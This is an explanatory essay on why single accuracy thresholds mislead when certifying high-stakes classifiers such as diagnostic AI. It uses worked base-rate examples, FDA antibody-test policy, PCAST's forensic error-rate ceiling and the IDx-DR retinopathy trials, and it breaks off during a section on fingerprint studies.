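# Why single accuracy thresholds fail to certify high-stakes AI, and what can replace them

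## What accuracy measures and how base rates change it

Certification is a formal decision by a regulator, court or accreditor to allow the use of a system for a stated purpose. The evidence is usually a test on cases with known answers, and accuracy is the share of those cases the system gets right. Accuracy is easy to understand and easy to write into a rule as a pass mark, such as 95%. But it depends on the mix of cases in the test as well as on the system, so a high score may be due to the mix rather than to a good system.

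Suppose a program screens 100,000 people for a disease that 1,000 of them have. The base rate, which medicine calls prevalence, is 1%. System A answers "no" for everybody. System B detects 90% of the people who have the disease and clears 95% of those who do not. System C answers "yes" less often, so it detects only 50% of those with the disease but clears 99.5% of those without it. Comparing each system's answers with who actually has the disease gives a two-by-two table, shown here for all three.

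| System | Answer | Have the disease (1,000) | Do not have it (99,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A | No | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| B | Yes | 900 | 4,950 |
| B | No | 100 | 94,050 |
| C | Yes | 500 | 495 |
| C | No | 500 | 98,505 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a system detects. For B it is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, so the false negative rate is 10%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that a system clears. For B it is 94,050 out of 99,000, or 95%, so the false positive rate is 5%. Each measure uses only one column of the table, so neither depends on how many people are in the other column.

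Accuracy is the share of all people, sick and healthy, that a model classifies correctly. B is right about 900 sick people and 94,050 healthy ones out of 100,000, so its accuracy is 94.95%. A is right about all 99,000 healthy people and scores 99%, while C scores 99.005%. A 95% pass mark therefore certifies A, even though it misses every sick person, and rejects B, which finds 90% of them.

Accuracy scores like system A's appear in real claims. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The news headline behind the figure described the app as "ruling out cancer" at that rate, which may mean that 99.8% of its "no" answers are correct. That would be no more reassuring, since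 99% of system A's "no" answers are correct too. Accuracy can also mislead when positives are common. If 90% of the mail in an inbox is spam, a filter that labels everything spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives this example in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) and concludes that overall accuracy is "not a particularly useful measure".

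### Why the base rate moves the score

The arithmetic behind all this fits on one line:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, with weights set by the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, specificity gets 99% of the weight. If B detected all 100 of the patients it now misses, its accuracy would rise by 0.1 percentage points. Lowering its false positive rate from 5% to 4.9% would raise accuracy by almost as much.

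Now take the same three systems to a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. Their sensitivity and specificity stay as they were.

| System | Answer | Have the disease (20,000) | Do not have it (80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A | No | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| B | Yes | 18,000 | 4,000 |
| B | No | 2,000 | 76,000 |
| C | Yes | 10,000 | 400 |
| C | No | 10,000 | 79,600 |

B now leads with 94%, C drops to 89.6% and A falls to 80%. The ranking has turned over although no system has changed.

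The pass mark behaves strangely as well. At 20% all three systems fail it. A passes wherever the base rate is 5% or lower, and C wherever it is below about 9%. B fails everywhere that anyone has the disease, because an average of 90% and 95% cannot reach 95%. So the rule never certifies the system that finds the most patients, and whether it certifies the other two depends on where the test took place. (Whether one standard can serve both a mass screening program and a specialist clinic is a harder question, which a later section takes up.)

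One fix is balanced accuracy, which averages sensitivity and specificity with equal weights. It gives A 50%, B 92.5% and C 74.75%, so the useless system, A, comes last. Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at a hypothetical base rate of 50%. Its weights therefore stay the same everywhere, but nobody has shown that they are right for any particular use.

Even at a fixed base rate, tests with the same overall accuracy can make very different errors. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US regulator's advice to companies that make such tests, gives an example. Two new tests are each compared with an older test on 572 people, and each agrees with it on 552 of them, or 96.5%. The first detects 40 of the 59 people the older test calls positive, so 19 of its 20 disagreements are apparent misses. The second detects 40 of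 41, and 19 of its 20 disagreements are apparent false alarms. For this reason, the agency "discourages the stand-alone use" of overall agreement.

Strictly, that example measures agreement with another fallible test. Accuracy needs a reference standard, which the FDA defines as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. Agreement with a fallible test also changes with the base rate. In another FDA example, the share of people with the condition falls from 23.2% to 7%, while both tests perform the same as before on people with the condition and on people without it. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, but positive agreement, which resembles sensitivity, drops from 90.9% to 76.8% because false positives make up more of the older test's positive results. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this effect only when they are calculated against patients' true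 condition. Even then, the FDA warns that both can differ between studies depending on the kinds of patients included.

### How far to trust a "yes"

A patient who gets a "yes" from system B will want to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of a system's "yes" answers that are correct. Neither sensitivity nor specificity measures it. Machine learning researchers call positive predictive value precision, and they call sensitivity recall.

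Bayes' rule supplies it. The probability of having the disease, given a "yes", is the probability of having the disease and getting a "yes", divided by the probability of getting a "yes" at all. There are two ways to get one: a person can have the disease and test positive, or be healthy and test positive by mistake. Hence:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

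At a base rate of 1%, the share of B's "yes" answers that are correct is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%, which matches the table's 900 correct answers among 5,850. B therefore raises more than five false alarms for every patient it finds. At a base rate of 20%, the share is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%, and B finds more than four patients for every false alarm. A judge who took B's 5% false positive rate to mean that any given "yes" is 95% likely to be right would be badly wrong at the 1% base rate and somewhat wrong at 20%.

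Predictive value also explains why C and A have almost the same accuracy at a 1% base rate. Compared with always answering "no", a system gains one correct answer for each patient it detects and loses one for each healthy person it flags. C detects 500 patients and wrongly flags 495 people, so it beats A by five correct answers per 100,000 people. B detects 900 and wrongly flags 4,950, so it trails A by 4,050. In general, a system is more accurate than "always no" only if more than half of its "yes" answers are correct. That requirement is sensible if a missed patient and a false alarm are equally bad, which is how accuracy treats them. For most diseases they are not equally bad, and a later section discusses how to weigh them.

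### Pass marks and cut-offs

Most systems compute a score for each case and output "yes" if the score is above a cut-off. People use the word "threshold" for both this cut-off and the pass mark, which causes much confusion. A certifier sets the pass mark and applies it once, to the results of a test, while whoever configures the system sets the cut-off, which the system applies to every case.

A, B and C could be one system with three different cut-offs. If the cut-off is higher than any score the system gives, it flags nobody, like A. Lowering the cut-off turns the system into C, then B. At a base rate of 1%, moving from C to B finds 400 more patients but raises 4,455 more false alarms, so accuracy falls. At 20%, the same move finds 8,000 more patients and raises 3,600 more false alarms, so accuracy rises. A developer who has B and faces a 95% pass mark at the lower base rate can pass without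 improving the system, by raising the cut-off to turn B into C, which leaves 400 more patients undetected.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Changing the cut-off moves the operator to another point on the same curve, while a better system has a higher curve. Some developers report the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This area measures how well the scores separate the two groups, but it does not specify which point on the curve the operator will use.

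In face recognition, the miss rate can depend heavily on the choice of cut-off. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which algorithms searched a gallery of 12 million people. With good portrait photos and no effective cut-off, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. An investigator can work without a cut-off because a human reviews the candidates. An unattended system needs one, or it will offer a candidate even when the person sought is not in the gallery. When the cut-off was set to allow a false positive in only one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery, the two most accurate algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in it, and the rest of the leading group missed more than 8%.

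Until July 1, 2026, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* let campus police use only algorithms with "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on a relevant NIST dataset. This is a minimum sensitivity, although it is labeled accuracy, and VPM News, a local broadcaster, told viewers that the law required "a 98% accuracy rate". The provision also asked for minimal variation between demographic groups, but it set no limit on false positives. The list of approved algorithms in the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) is headed "R=1, T=0", NIST's notation for looking only at the top candidate with the cut-off at zero. On the 2021 figures, the best algorithms would easily exceed 98% at that setting but fall short at the stricter one.

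Virginia's statute set an accuracy threshold and also barred police from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. That restriction fits a tool that produces leads for humans to check, but the threshold itself did not tie approval to that use. The version of the statute in force since July 2026 has no accuracy figure and bars campus police from buying or deploying the technology unless another statute expressly authorizes it.

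### Two fields with experience of the problem

Certifiers of AI have little established practice to follow. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify a figure. The European Commission has told the standards bodies that "accuracy" here means the ability to perform the intended task and should not be confused with the statistical measure (Uberti-Bona Marin et al.). Independent bodies must assess some of these systems before they are sold, but most developers may assess their own.

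Forensic examination and diagnostic testing make good comparisons with high-stakes AI because the decisions take such a similar form. An examiner reports whether a fingerprint came from the suspect, and a test reports whether a patient has an infection. Mistakes in either direction can do grave harm. People in both fields have also argued publicly about what counts as adequate testing, using named methods and published numbers.

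Many forensic methods began as rough aids to police investigation, and courts admitted them for decades before anyone measured their errors. In 2009 the US National Research Council found that much forensic evidence, including bite marks and firearm comparisons, was used in criminal trials without "any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates ...". In 2016 PCAST, the council of scientists that advised President Obama, rejected the common argument that long experience can replace testing. Casework cannot supply error rates because the examiner in a real case generally has no independent way to learn the right answer, and so cannot tell which column of the two-by-two table the case belongs in. The PCAST report drew enough objections that the council issued an addendum within four months (PCAST, 2017), and NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, reminded prosecutors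 that the report was not binding on them or the courts.

In diagnostics, the dispute was over how companies filled in the table. Many compared a new test with an imperfect older one, retested only the specimens on which the two disagreed, and corrected the table to match the retest. The FDA put the practice before its advisory panels in 1998 and issued final guidance against it in 2007. In the agency's illustration, a new test agrees with the old one on 211 of 220 specimens, or 95.9%. The nine disputed specimens are then retested with a better test, which matches the new test on eight, so the company reports 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But the two original tests had also given the same wrong answer on seven specimens that nobody rechecked, and the new test's true accuracy was 96.4%. The correction can only raise the score, and the FDA notes that settling the disagreements by tossing a coin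 would raise it too.

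## The case for one pass mark

The case for a single pass mark is mostly administrative. If a regulator publishes the mark in advance, developers know what they must achieve before they pay for trials, and a rejected applicant can check that competitors faced the same test. An official needs little expertise to compare a score with a pass mark, while case-by-case review takes scarce specialists and gives companies room to argue. A company whose product misses too many sick patients can say that the product is cheap or fast, or that the trial drew unusual patients, and a reviewer with no fixed standard has to consider each argument on its merits. A common pass mark also helps buyers who cannot run their own trials.

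Any fixed pass mark will reject some useful systems and accept some poor ones. It may still be the better choice if case-by-case judgment would lead to more mistakes or take too long for the decisions to matter. The alternative to a crude standard is often no standard, and the United States tried something close to that in the spring of 2020.

### Antibody tests in 2020

Antibody tests look for the immune system's response to a virus, so they can reveal a past infection but are a poor guide to a current one. In an emergency, the FDA normally grants new tests an emergency use authorization, which takes less evidence than full approval but still requires the agency to review the data. On March 16, 2020, it let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without that authorization. A company had to validate its own test, notify the agency, and state on its reports that the FDA had not reviewed the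 test and that the results could not diagnose a current infection. Shah and Shuren (2020) wrote in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the agency did this because doctors were not supposed to diagnose anyone with these tests and researchers needed them quickly to find out how far the virus had spread. The FDA also meant to limit the tests to certified laboratories with the expertise to choose good ones.

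West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) report in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* that more than 175 tests reached the market. Some of the sellers were better known for scar lotion or "male enhancement powder", and one falsely claimed to have FDA authorization. The FDA listed the tests on its website, which made unreviewed products look official. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose active infections. No regulator had checked the manufacturer's advertised specificity of 97%, and the true figure was close to 20%.

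The FDA changed course in two steps. In late April it offered a shared "umbrella" authorization to tests that reached 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in an independent evaluation at the National Cancer Institute or another government laboratory. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that these figures were in line with the tests the FDA had already authorized, which suggests that the agency based its minimums on what decent products could do rather than on a calculation of the consequences of errors. On May 4 the FDA recommended minimums for all developers of antibody tests and gave commercial manufacturers already on the market ten business days to apply for authorization and submit their data.

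Anyone can check a test against these minimums. The October 2021 version of the FDA's *Serology Template for Test Developers* recommends using samples from at least 30 people with a confirmed infection and 75 without one. At those sizes, a test passes if it makes no more than three mistakes in each group. A test that distinguishes IgM antibodies, which appear first, from IgG antibodies must also detect IgM in at least 70% of the positive samples and IgG in at least 90%. *FDA Tightens the Rules for Antibody Serology Test Manufacturers*, a summary of the original May 2020 version by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the same overall minimums and sample sizes. The minimums are formally recommendations, but the firm warned that the FDA would expect a company to stop distributing a test if it could not resolve the agency's concerns in time.

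The FDA could also use the minimums to judge its own earlier decisions. When Tim Stenzel, the head of its diagnostics office, explained them on May 6, the trade publication BioWorld remarked that some tests already available under the emergency policy might struggle to meet them. By then the National Cancer Institute was testing products on a common panel of 30 positive and 80 negative frozen samples, which made their scores much easier to compare than figures from each company's own study. In June the FDA revoked the authorization of a Chembio test that had performed poorly in this evaluation, and it later did the same to an Autobio test.

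The FDA delisted many more tests that it had never authorized. It posted its first removal list on May 21, with 27 manufacturers by Reuters' count, according to ASCP's *FDA Removes 27 Companies From List Of Vendors Who Have Notified Agency* (2020). By February 1, 2021, the agency had removed 225 listings, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert, according to an editorial by Stenzel and Jeffrey Shuren, the FDA's head of medical devices, excerpted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). West and colleagues put the number of removed tests at 240 that spring, compared with 75 authorizations for antibody and similar tests.

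The 240 tests were removed on three grounds, so the figure is not a count of tests that failed a pass mark. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2020) explains that the first list consisted of tests that manufacturers had withdrawn and tests with no authorization or pending request for one. Poor performance was a further ground for removal, according to CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories, but the totals do not separate the three. Some companies probably withdrew tests they knew would fail, which is how a published pass mark saves a regulator work. Others may have been unwilling to file the paperwork. The minimums, the deadline and the government's own testing were also introduced within about a week of one another, so nobody can say how much each achieved.

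The comparison with having no standard is much clearer. Shuren and Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have let antibody tests onto the market without review. West and colleagues go further, arguing that future emergency authorizations should require minimum sensitivity and specificity from the start, tested on at least 100 samples of each kind. They also complain that the FDA never recalled the tests companies had already sold. A pass mark controls entry to the market, and a regulator needs other powers to deal with products already in use.

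An AI regulator with hundreds of untested products already on sale would be in much the same position as the FDA in April 2020, and should probably copy what the FDA did that May. But even in an emergency, the FDA used two numbers. Where 5% of people have antibodies, a test that always reads "negative", like system A, would meet a 95% pass mark for accuracy but fail the FDA's minimum for sensitivity.

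The two minimums, 90% and 95%, happen to describe system B from the previous section, and they inherit its weakness at low base rates. If 5% of the people tested have antibodies, the positive predictive value of a test that just passes is:

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.045 ÷ 0.0925 ≈ 49%

So slightly more than half of the people who test positive have no antibodies. At least one authorized test, ADVAITE's RapCov, was almost exactly this accurate. It correctly identified 27 of 30 positive samples and 99 of 104 negative ones. The FDA's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance* lists its positive predictive value as 49.6% where 5% of people have antibodies and 82.4% where 20% do. One of Abbott's tests, which correctly identified all 88 positive samples and 1,066 of 1,070 negative ones, has a positive predictive value of 93.4% where 5% have antibodies. A buyer who knows only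 that both tests passed can't see this difference.

This mattered because many people wanted a positive result as permission to stop taking precautions. To deal with the problem, the FDA advised that where few people have antibodies, a positive result generally needs confirmation by a second test, typically one that looks for antibodies to a different viral protein. If two tests just met the minimums and made their mistakes independently, about 94% of people who tested positive on both would have antibodies. The same pass mark can therefore be much too low when people are tested once but adequate when they are tested twice.

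### PCAST's 5% ceiling

No agency licenses forensic methods for use in American courts. Judges decide whether to admit expert testimony, and the Federal Rules of Evidence require them to consider whether it rests on "reliable principles and methods" and whether the expert has applied those reliably. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) tried to explain what a scientist would mean by these words.

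For the first requirement, PCAST proposed a standard called foundational validity. A method meets this standard if studies have shown that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result when analyzing the same samples again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate. Researchers must have measured all three, and the levels must suit the intended use. Foundational validity means that a method can work in principle. PCAST used a separate term, validity as applied, for whether a particular examiner can use the method and did so properly in the case at hand.

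Most of the disputed methods depend on an examiner's judgment. For these, PCAST would accept only black-box studies, which score examiners' answers against the known truth, regardless of how the examiners reached them. It wanted more than one such study, by separate groups with no stake in the outcome, measuring both the false positive rate and sensitivity. Without these studies, PCAST argued, an examiner's statement that two samples look alike has no value as evidence.

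In an appendix on statistics, PCAST wrote that for a method to count as reliable, its false positive rate "should certainly be less than 5 percent", and that a considerably lower rate may be appropriate for some uses. PCAST did not explain where the figure came from, but said it cared most about false positives because they can lead directly to wrongful convictions.

A judge with no training in statistics can apply such a ceiling, at least to a method that somebody has tested properly. Bitemark analysis is an easy case, since the few existing studies typically found false positive rates above 10%. Hair comparison is harder. The FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under the microscope in real cases, and 11% came from different people. That 11% is the share of reported matches that were wrong, not the false positive rate, so a judge cannot compare it with the 5% ceiling.

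PCAST treated the 5% ceiling as only one of several minimum conditions. For firearms analysis, in which examiners link a bullet or cartridge case to a particular gun, it found one well-designed study. A cautious estimate, allowing for the study's limited size, put the false positive rate at no more than 2.2%. PCAST still concluded that the method fell short, because no second study had confirmed the result.

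The addendum of January 2017 loosened the 5% ceiling. PCAST now asked whether examiners get the right answer "with acceptable frequency for the intended application", and added in a footnote that the acceptable error rate "depends on context". In the original report, context could only lower the ceiling, but the footnote contains no such limit. The new standard is easier to defend, since no single error rate suits every use. But it loses the main attraction of having a number, because a judge can no longer look up whether 6% is too high for a burglary trial.

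### Objections from prosecutors and laboratories

The objections that PCAST answered in the addendum were mostly about whether anyone needed to measure error rates at all and which studies should count. They had little to do with the 5% figure.

Many forensic organizations agreed that black-box studies were valuable but held that a method could be valid without them. They cited examiners' experience, professional standards and training, and research suggesting that no two fingerprints or shoes are exactly alike. PCAST replied that none of them had identified another way to establish how often examiners are right. (Fingerprints may well be unique, but an examiner can still mistake a smudged one for someone else's.) A committee that sets standards for hair and other trace evidence conceded that nobody knew the error rate of hair comparison. PCAST considered the discipline unscientific for that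 reason, but the committee denied that the unknown error rate made it "any less scientific".

Firearms examiners defended an older kind of study, in which participants sort a whole set of bullets or cartridge cases, on the grounds that it resembles real casework. PCAST answered that participants can get hints from the set itself. In the most extreme version, the correct gun is always among the options, and studies of that kind had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold. A low limit on error rates therefore gives little assurance if the people who want to pass can choose a test like this one.

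The fingerprint committee had the more practical worry that if black-box studies were the only route to acceptance, they might take limited research money away from work on replacing examiners' judgment with objective measurement. PCAST partly agreed. It thought that money would now be better spent on objective methods where good black-box studies already existed, as they did for fingerprints.

Prosecutors also attacked PCAST itself. The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA (2016)) accused it of "pervasive bias", arguing that it demanded studies by people with no stake in the outcome while some of its own members had one. Conflicts of interest are a fair concern with any body that sets a pass mark, but PCAST's membership does not affect whether bitemark examiners can identify a biter. The Justice Department made a more testable complaint on the day the report came out, saying that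 PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet its own criteria. PCAST invited everyone to send such studies, received responses from 26 parties, and considered the more than 400 papers they cited, most of which it had already reviewed. In December the department said it had no additional studies to offer.

### Kaye's critique

David Kaye, a law professor who specializes in scientific evidence, largely agreed with PCAST about testing but made the most careful criticism of its 5% rule. In *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017), he asked where the figure came from and whether it could serve its purpose.

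He traced it to significance testing. A researcher who tests a hypothesis starts from a "null" assumption, for example that a drug has no effect, and rejects it only if the data would be surprising if it were true. By convention, the chance of rejecting a true null assumption should be no more than 5%. If the null assumption is that two fingerprints come from different people, declaring a match means rejecting it, and the false positive rate is the chance of doing so wrongly. PCAST's figure therefore follows an established convention. The convention goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1926 called it convenient and allowed that others might prefer 2% or 1%, and some researchers now want 0.5%.

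A convention among scientists does not settle what courts should admit, either. PCAST had suggested that a lower rate might be appropriate for some uses, and Kaye took this to reflect the fear of convicting innocent people. He argued that the law already deals with that fear by requiring the prosecution's evidence as a whole to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It does not apply a stricter standard to each item of evidence when the charges are more serious. A fingerprint match is equally informative in a murder trial and a civil suit. If "scientific reliability" varies with the importance of the case, it is partly a judgment about what is socially acceptable.

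His main objection is mathematical. Evidence is valuable to the extent that it changes the probability of something the court cares about, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

The ratio in brackets measures the strength of a reported match. (A later section covers whether examiners should report such ratios to the court.) The ratio depends on sensitivity as well as the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 5%, a method with 95% sensitivity multiplies the odds by 19, and one with 50% sensitivity multiplies them by 10. PCAST wrote that both measures are necessary to judge a method's value and warned against tests with very low sensitivity, but it set a figure only for the false positive rate.

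Kaye then imagines a method with 70% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, both well established by experiment. It fails PCAST's rule by a wide margin. Suppose the other evidence gives a one in three probability, or odds of 1 to 2, that the samples share a source. A match multiplies those odds by seven, to 7 to 2, which raises the probability from 33% to 78%. Kaye sees no reason why a jury should have to ignore a result this informative when a doctor would not.

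The rule also passes methods that it should fail. The table adds two of them, and the second is an examiner who ignores the samples and declares a match at random in one comparison out of 25.

| Method | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Below 5%? | Odds multiplied by | A 33% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaye's example | 70% | 10% | No | 7 | 78% |
| Low sensitivity | 20% | 4% | Yes | 5 | 71% |
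| Random matches | 4% | 4% | Yes | 1 | 33% |

A court that looked only at the false positive rate would admit the random examiner's worthless evidence and exclude the strongest evidence of the three.

### Do juries need a floor?

PCAST had already rejected a comparison with medicine that was different from Kaye's. The fingerprint committee had argued that doctors often treat patients on the basis of experience, without hard evidence. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and may follow a hunch, while an expert witness may not. That is a good answer to the committee, but Kaye's imaginary examiner relies on a method with known but high error rates, not on a hunch.

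A better reply is that jurors, unlike doctors, may give uncertain evidence too much weight. In 1975 a federal appeals court warned that jurors were likely to see scientific evidence as surrounded by "an aura of near infallibility", and judges have since excluded weak forensic testimony for similar reasons. If jurors treat every match as close to certain, evidence that should raise a probability from 33% to 78% will raise it to nearly 100%, and the defendant may be better off if the jurors never hear it.

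The history of forensic testimony gives this argument some force. A Justice Department and FBI review of old hair-comparison cases found that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases where their testimony was used against a defendant at trial. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, a figure that assumed every mistake had been discovered. Jurors could hardly allow for errors when experts told them there were almost none.

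Kaye would fix the testimony. He argues that if examiners state their measured error rates and admit how subjective the procedure is, the aura should fade, and a blanket ban on methods with error rates above 5% would then be unsound. His argument depends on judges and jurors being able to understand what they hear. PCAST doubted that many jurors would understand how their prior beliefs should affect the probability that a match is correct. The disagreement is therefore about an empirical question, whether ordinary people who are told that a method wrongly declares a match 10% of the time will give its results roughly the right weight.

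If they will not, and courts do need a floor, it could take account of sensitivity as well as the false positive rate. For example, a court could require that a match multiply the odds by at least ten. This would exclude Kaye's method, as PCAST's ceiling does, and also the two methods in the table that the ceiling lets through. Such a rule is as easy to publish as the ceiling and almost as easy to apply. It requires measurements of both rates, but the FDA asked test makers for both even during a pandemic.

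## The case for separate error rates with confidence limits

Regulators of diagnostic tests usually ask for both sensitivity and specificity, with two conditions that a simple pass mark lacks. The developer must set a target for each measure before collecting data, and the results must be good enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. In its strictest form, the second condition requires the lower confidence limit for each measure to exceed its target. This limit is the lowest true value reasonably compatible with the results, so a test can fail even if its observed score is well above the target.

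Separate targets keep out a test like system A and also let a regulator set different requirements for different uses. The World Health Organization does this in its target product profiles, which tell developers what a product should be able to do. Each profile covers one use and gives a minimal and an optimal value for each characteristic. In the 2014 profiles for tuberculosis, a triage test, which only decides who gets a further test, needs at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and ideally 95% and 80%. A diagnostic test to replace the microscope, whose result can send a patient into months of treatment, needs 98% specificity.

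The FDA's 2007 guidance asks companies to report both measures with confidence intervals, which give an upper and a lower limit. This is because a study can only estimate a test's true sensitivity, and the estimate is less precise with fewer participants. The EQUATOR Network's *Estimates of accuracy* warns researchers that "overoptimism lurks" where estimates are imprecise.

### What 30 samples can show

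The FDA's antibody-test minimums allowed three misses in 30 positive samples. Suppose a test's true sensitivity is 88%, so that it ought to fail a 90% pass mark. If its mistakes are independent, the probability of exactly k misses is:

(number of ways to choose k samples from 30) × 0.12^k × 0.88^(30 − k)

The probabilities of zero, one, two and three misses are 2.2%, 8.8%, 17.5% and 22.2%, so a test with a true sensitivity of 88% passes about 51% of the time. A much worse test, with a true sensitivity of 80%, passes 12% of the time, and a good one with 95% fails 6% of the time. Larger samples help, but slowly. With 300 positive samples and 30 misses allowed, the 88% test still passes about one time in six.

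A company that quietly ran the 30-sample trial three times would have an 88% chance of passing at least once. The target and the trial therefore both need to be fixed beforehand, and a certifier should ask about every trial a company has run.

The lower confidence limit is the true rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time. For 27 correct out of 30, that rate is about 76%. A test with an observed sensitivity of 90% could therefore still miss almost a quarter of the people it should detect.

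If the FDA had required the limit to reach 90%, only a score of 30 out of 30 would have passed, and a test with a true sensitivity of 95% would get that score just 21% of the time. Such a test would need about 200 positive samples to have an 80% chance of passing. In a screening program with a base rate of 1%, finding 200 patients means testing about 20,000 people. Strict limits therefore require large studies, especially for rare conditions, and regulators often accept weaker limits.

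### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR determines from photographs of the retina whether a patient needs to see a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorized by the FDA in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence.

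The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on the design. In 2017, ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at an independent center graded them by majority vote without seeing IDx-DR's output. A contractor locked the software and held the results, so the company could not adjust the system during the trial. Partway through, the clinics began seeking out people with high blood sugar to find enough patients with the disease. The statisticians corrected the specificity for this, using a method they had chosen in advance.

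IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). It could grade 819 of the 852 patients for whom the reading center had an answer, or 96.1%. (A later section covers how to count the others.)

The paper reports that these results exceeded preset targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The observed scores did, but the formal test only required the trial to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%. The lower confidence limit for specificity also exceeds the 82.5% target, but the lower limit for sensitivity is 81.8%, short of 85%. The trial therefore gave strong evidence that IDx-DR detects more than three quarters of patients with the disease, but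 left open whether it detects 85%. Another 40 participants had no usable grading from the reading center. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above 75%.

A floor of 75% seems defensible, as long as nobody presents 85% as the figure the trial proved. For a system whose true sensitivity is about 87%, an 80% chance of proving a sensitivity above 85% would require roughly 2,000 patients with the disease by a standard sample-size formula, ten times as many as the trial had. Earlier studies had also found that ophthalmologists examining patients by eye detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

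### Later autonomous devices

Later developers have used the same general design with different numbers. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS, a rival to IDx-DR that needs one photograph per eye instead of two. Most of the team work for the system's maker. The goals were 82% sensitivity, which was lower than IDx-DR's goal, and 87% specificity, which was higher. In the table, "limit" means the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

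| Study | Sensitivity: goal | Observed | Limit | Specificity: goal | Observed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera | 82% | 93.0% | 83.3% | 87% | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera, first study | 82% | 92% | 79% | 87% | 94% | 90% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera, second study | 82% | 93% | 80% | 87% | 89% | 85% |

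Every observed score beats its goal, but only the desktop study's confidence limits clear both goals. The second handheld study's limits clear neither. Sensitivity was almost the same in all three AEYE-DS studies, so its confidence limits differ mostly because of sample size. The reported percentages imply that about 57 patients in the desktop study had the disease, compared with about 37 in the first handheld study. The FDA cleared the system in 2022 and again in 2024 based on these studies. FDA clearance therefore does not guarantee that a device has met its stated goals at the confidence limit, and the handheld version has not.

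The AEYE-DS developers also measured whether the answer stays the same when the photographs are taken again, which the IDx-DR trial did not report. Three operators each photographed about 20 patients repeatedly with two cameras of the same type. When the same operator repeated the photographs, the results agreed about 99% of the time. Results from different operators agreed 98% of the time with the desktop camera and 95% with the handheld one.

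A 2023 trial tested IDx-DR's successor at eight primary care clinics, again with FDA advice on the endpoints and statistics. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, enrollment began on March 3 and the company publicly registered the endpoints on March 29. The delay of less than four weeks is unlikely to have mattered much, but registering endpoints before the first patient enrolls would remove the doubt.

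### Upper limits on fingerprint errors

Examiners may make false identifications more often than a study observed, so PCAST wanted jurors to hear the upper 95% confidence limit on the false positive rate. It found only two properly designed black-box studies of fingerprint examination, and their results differed widely.

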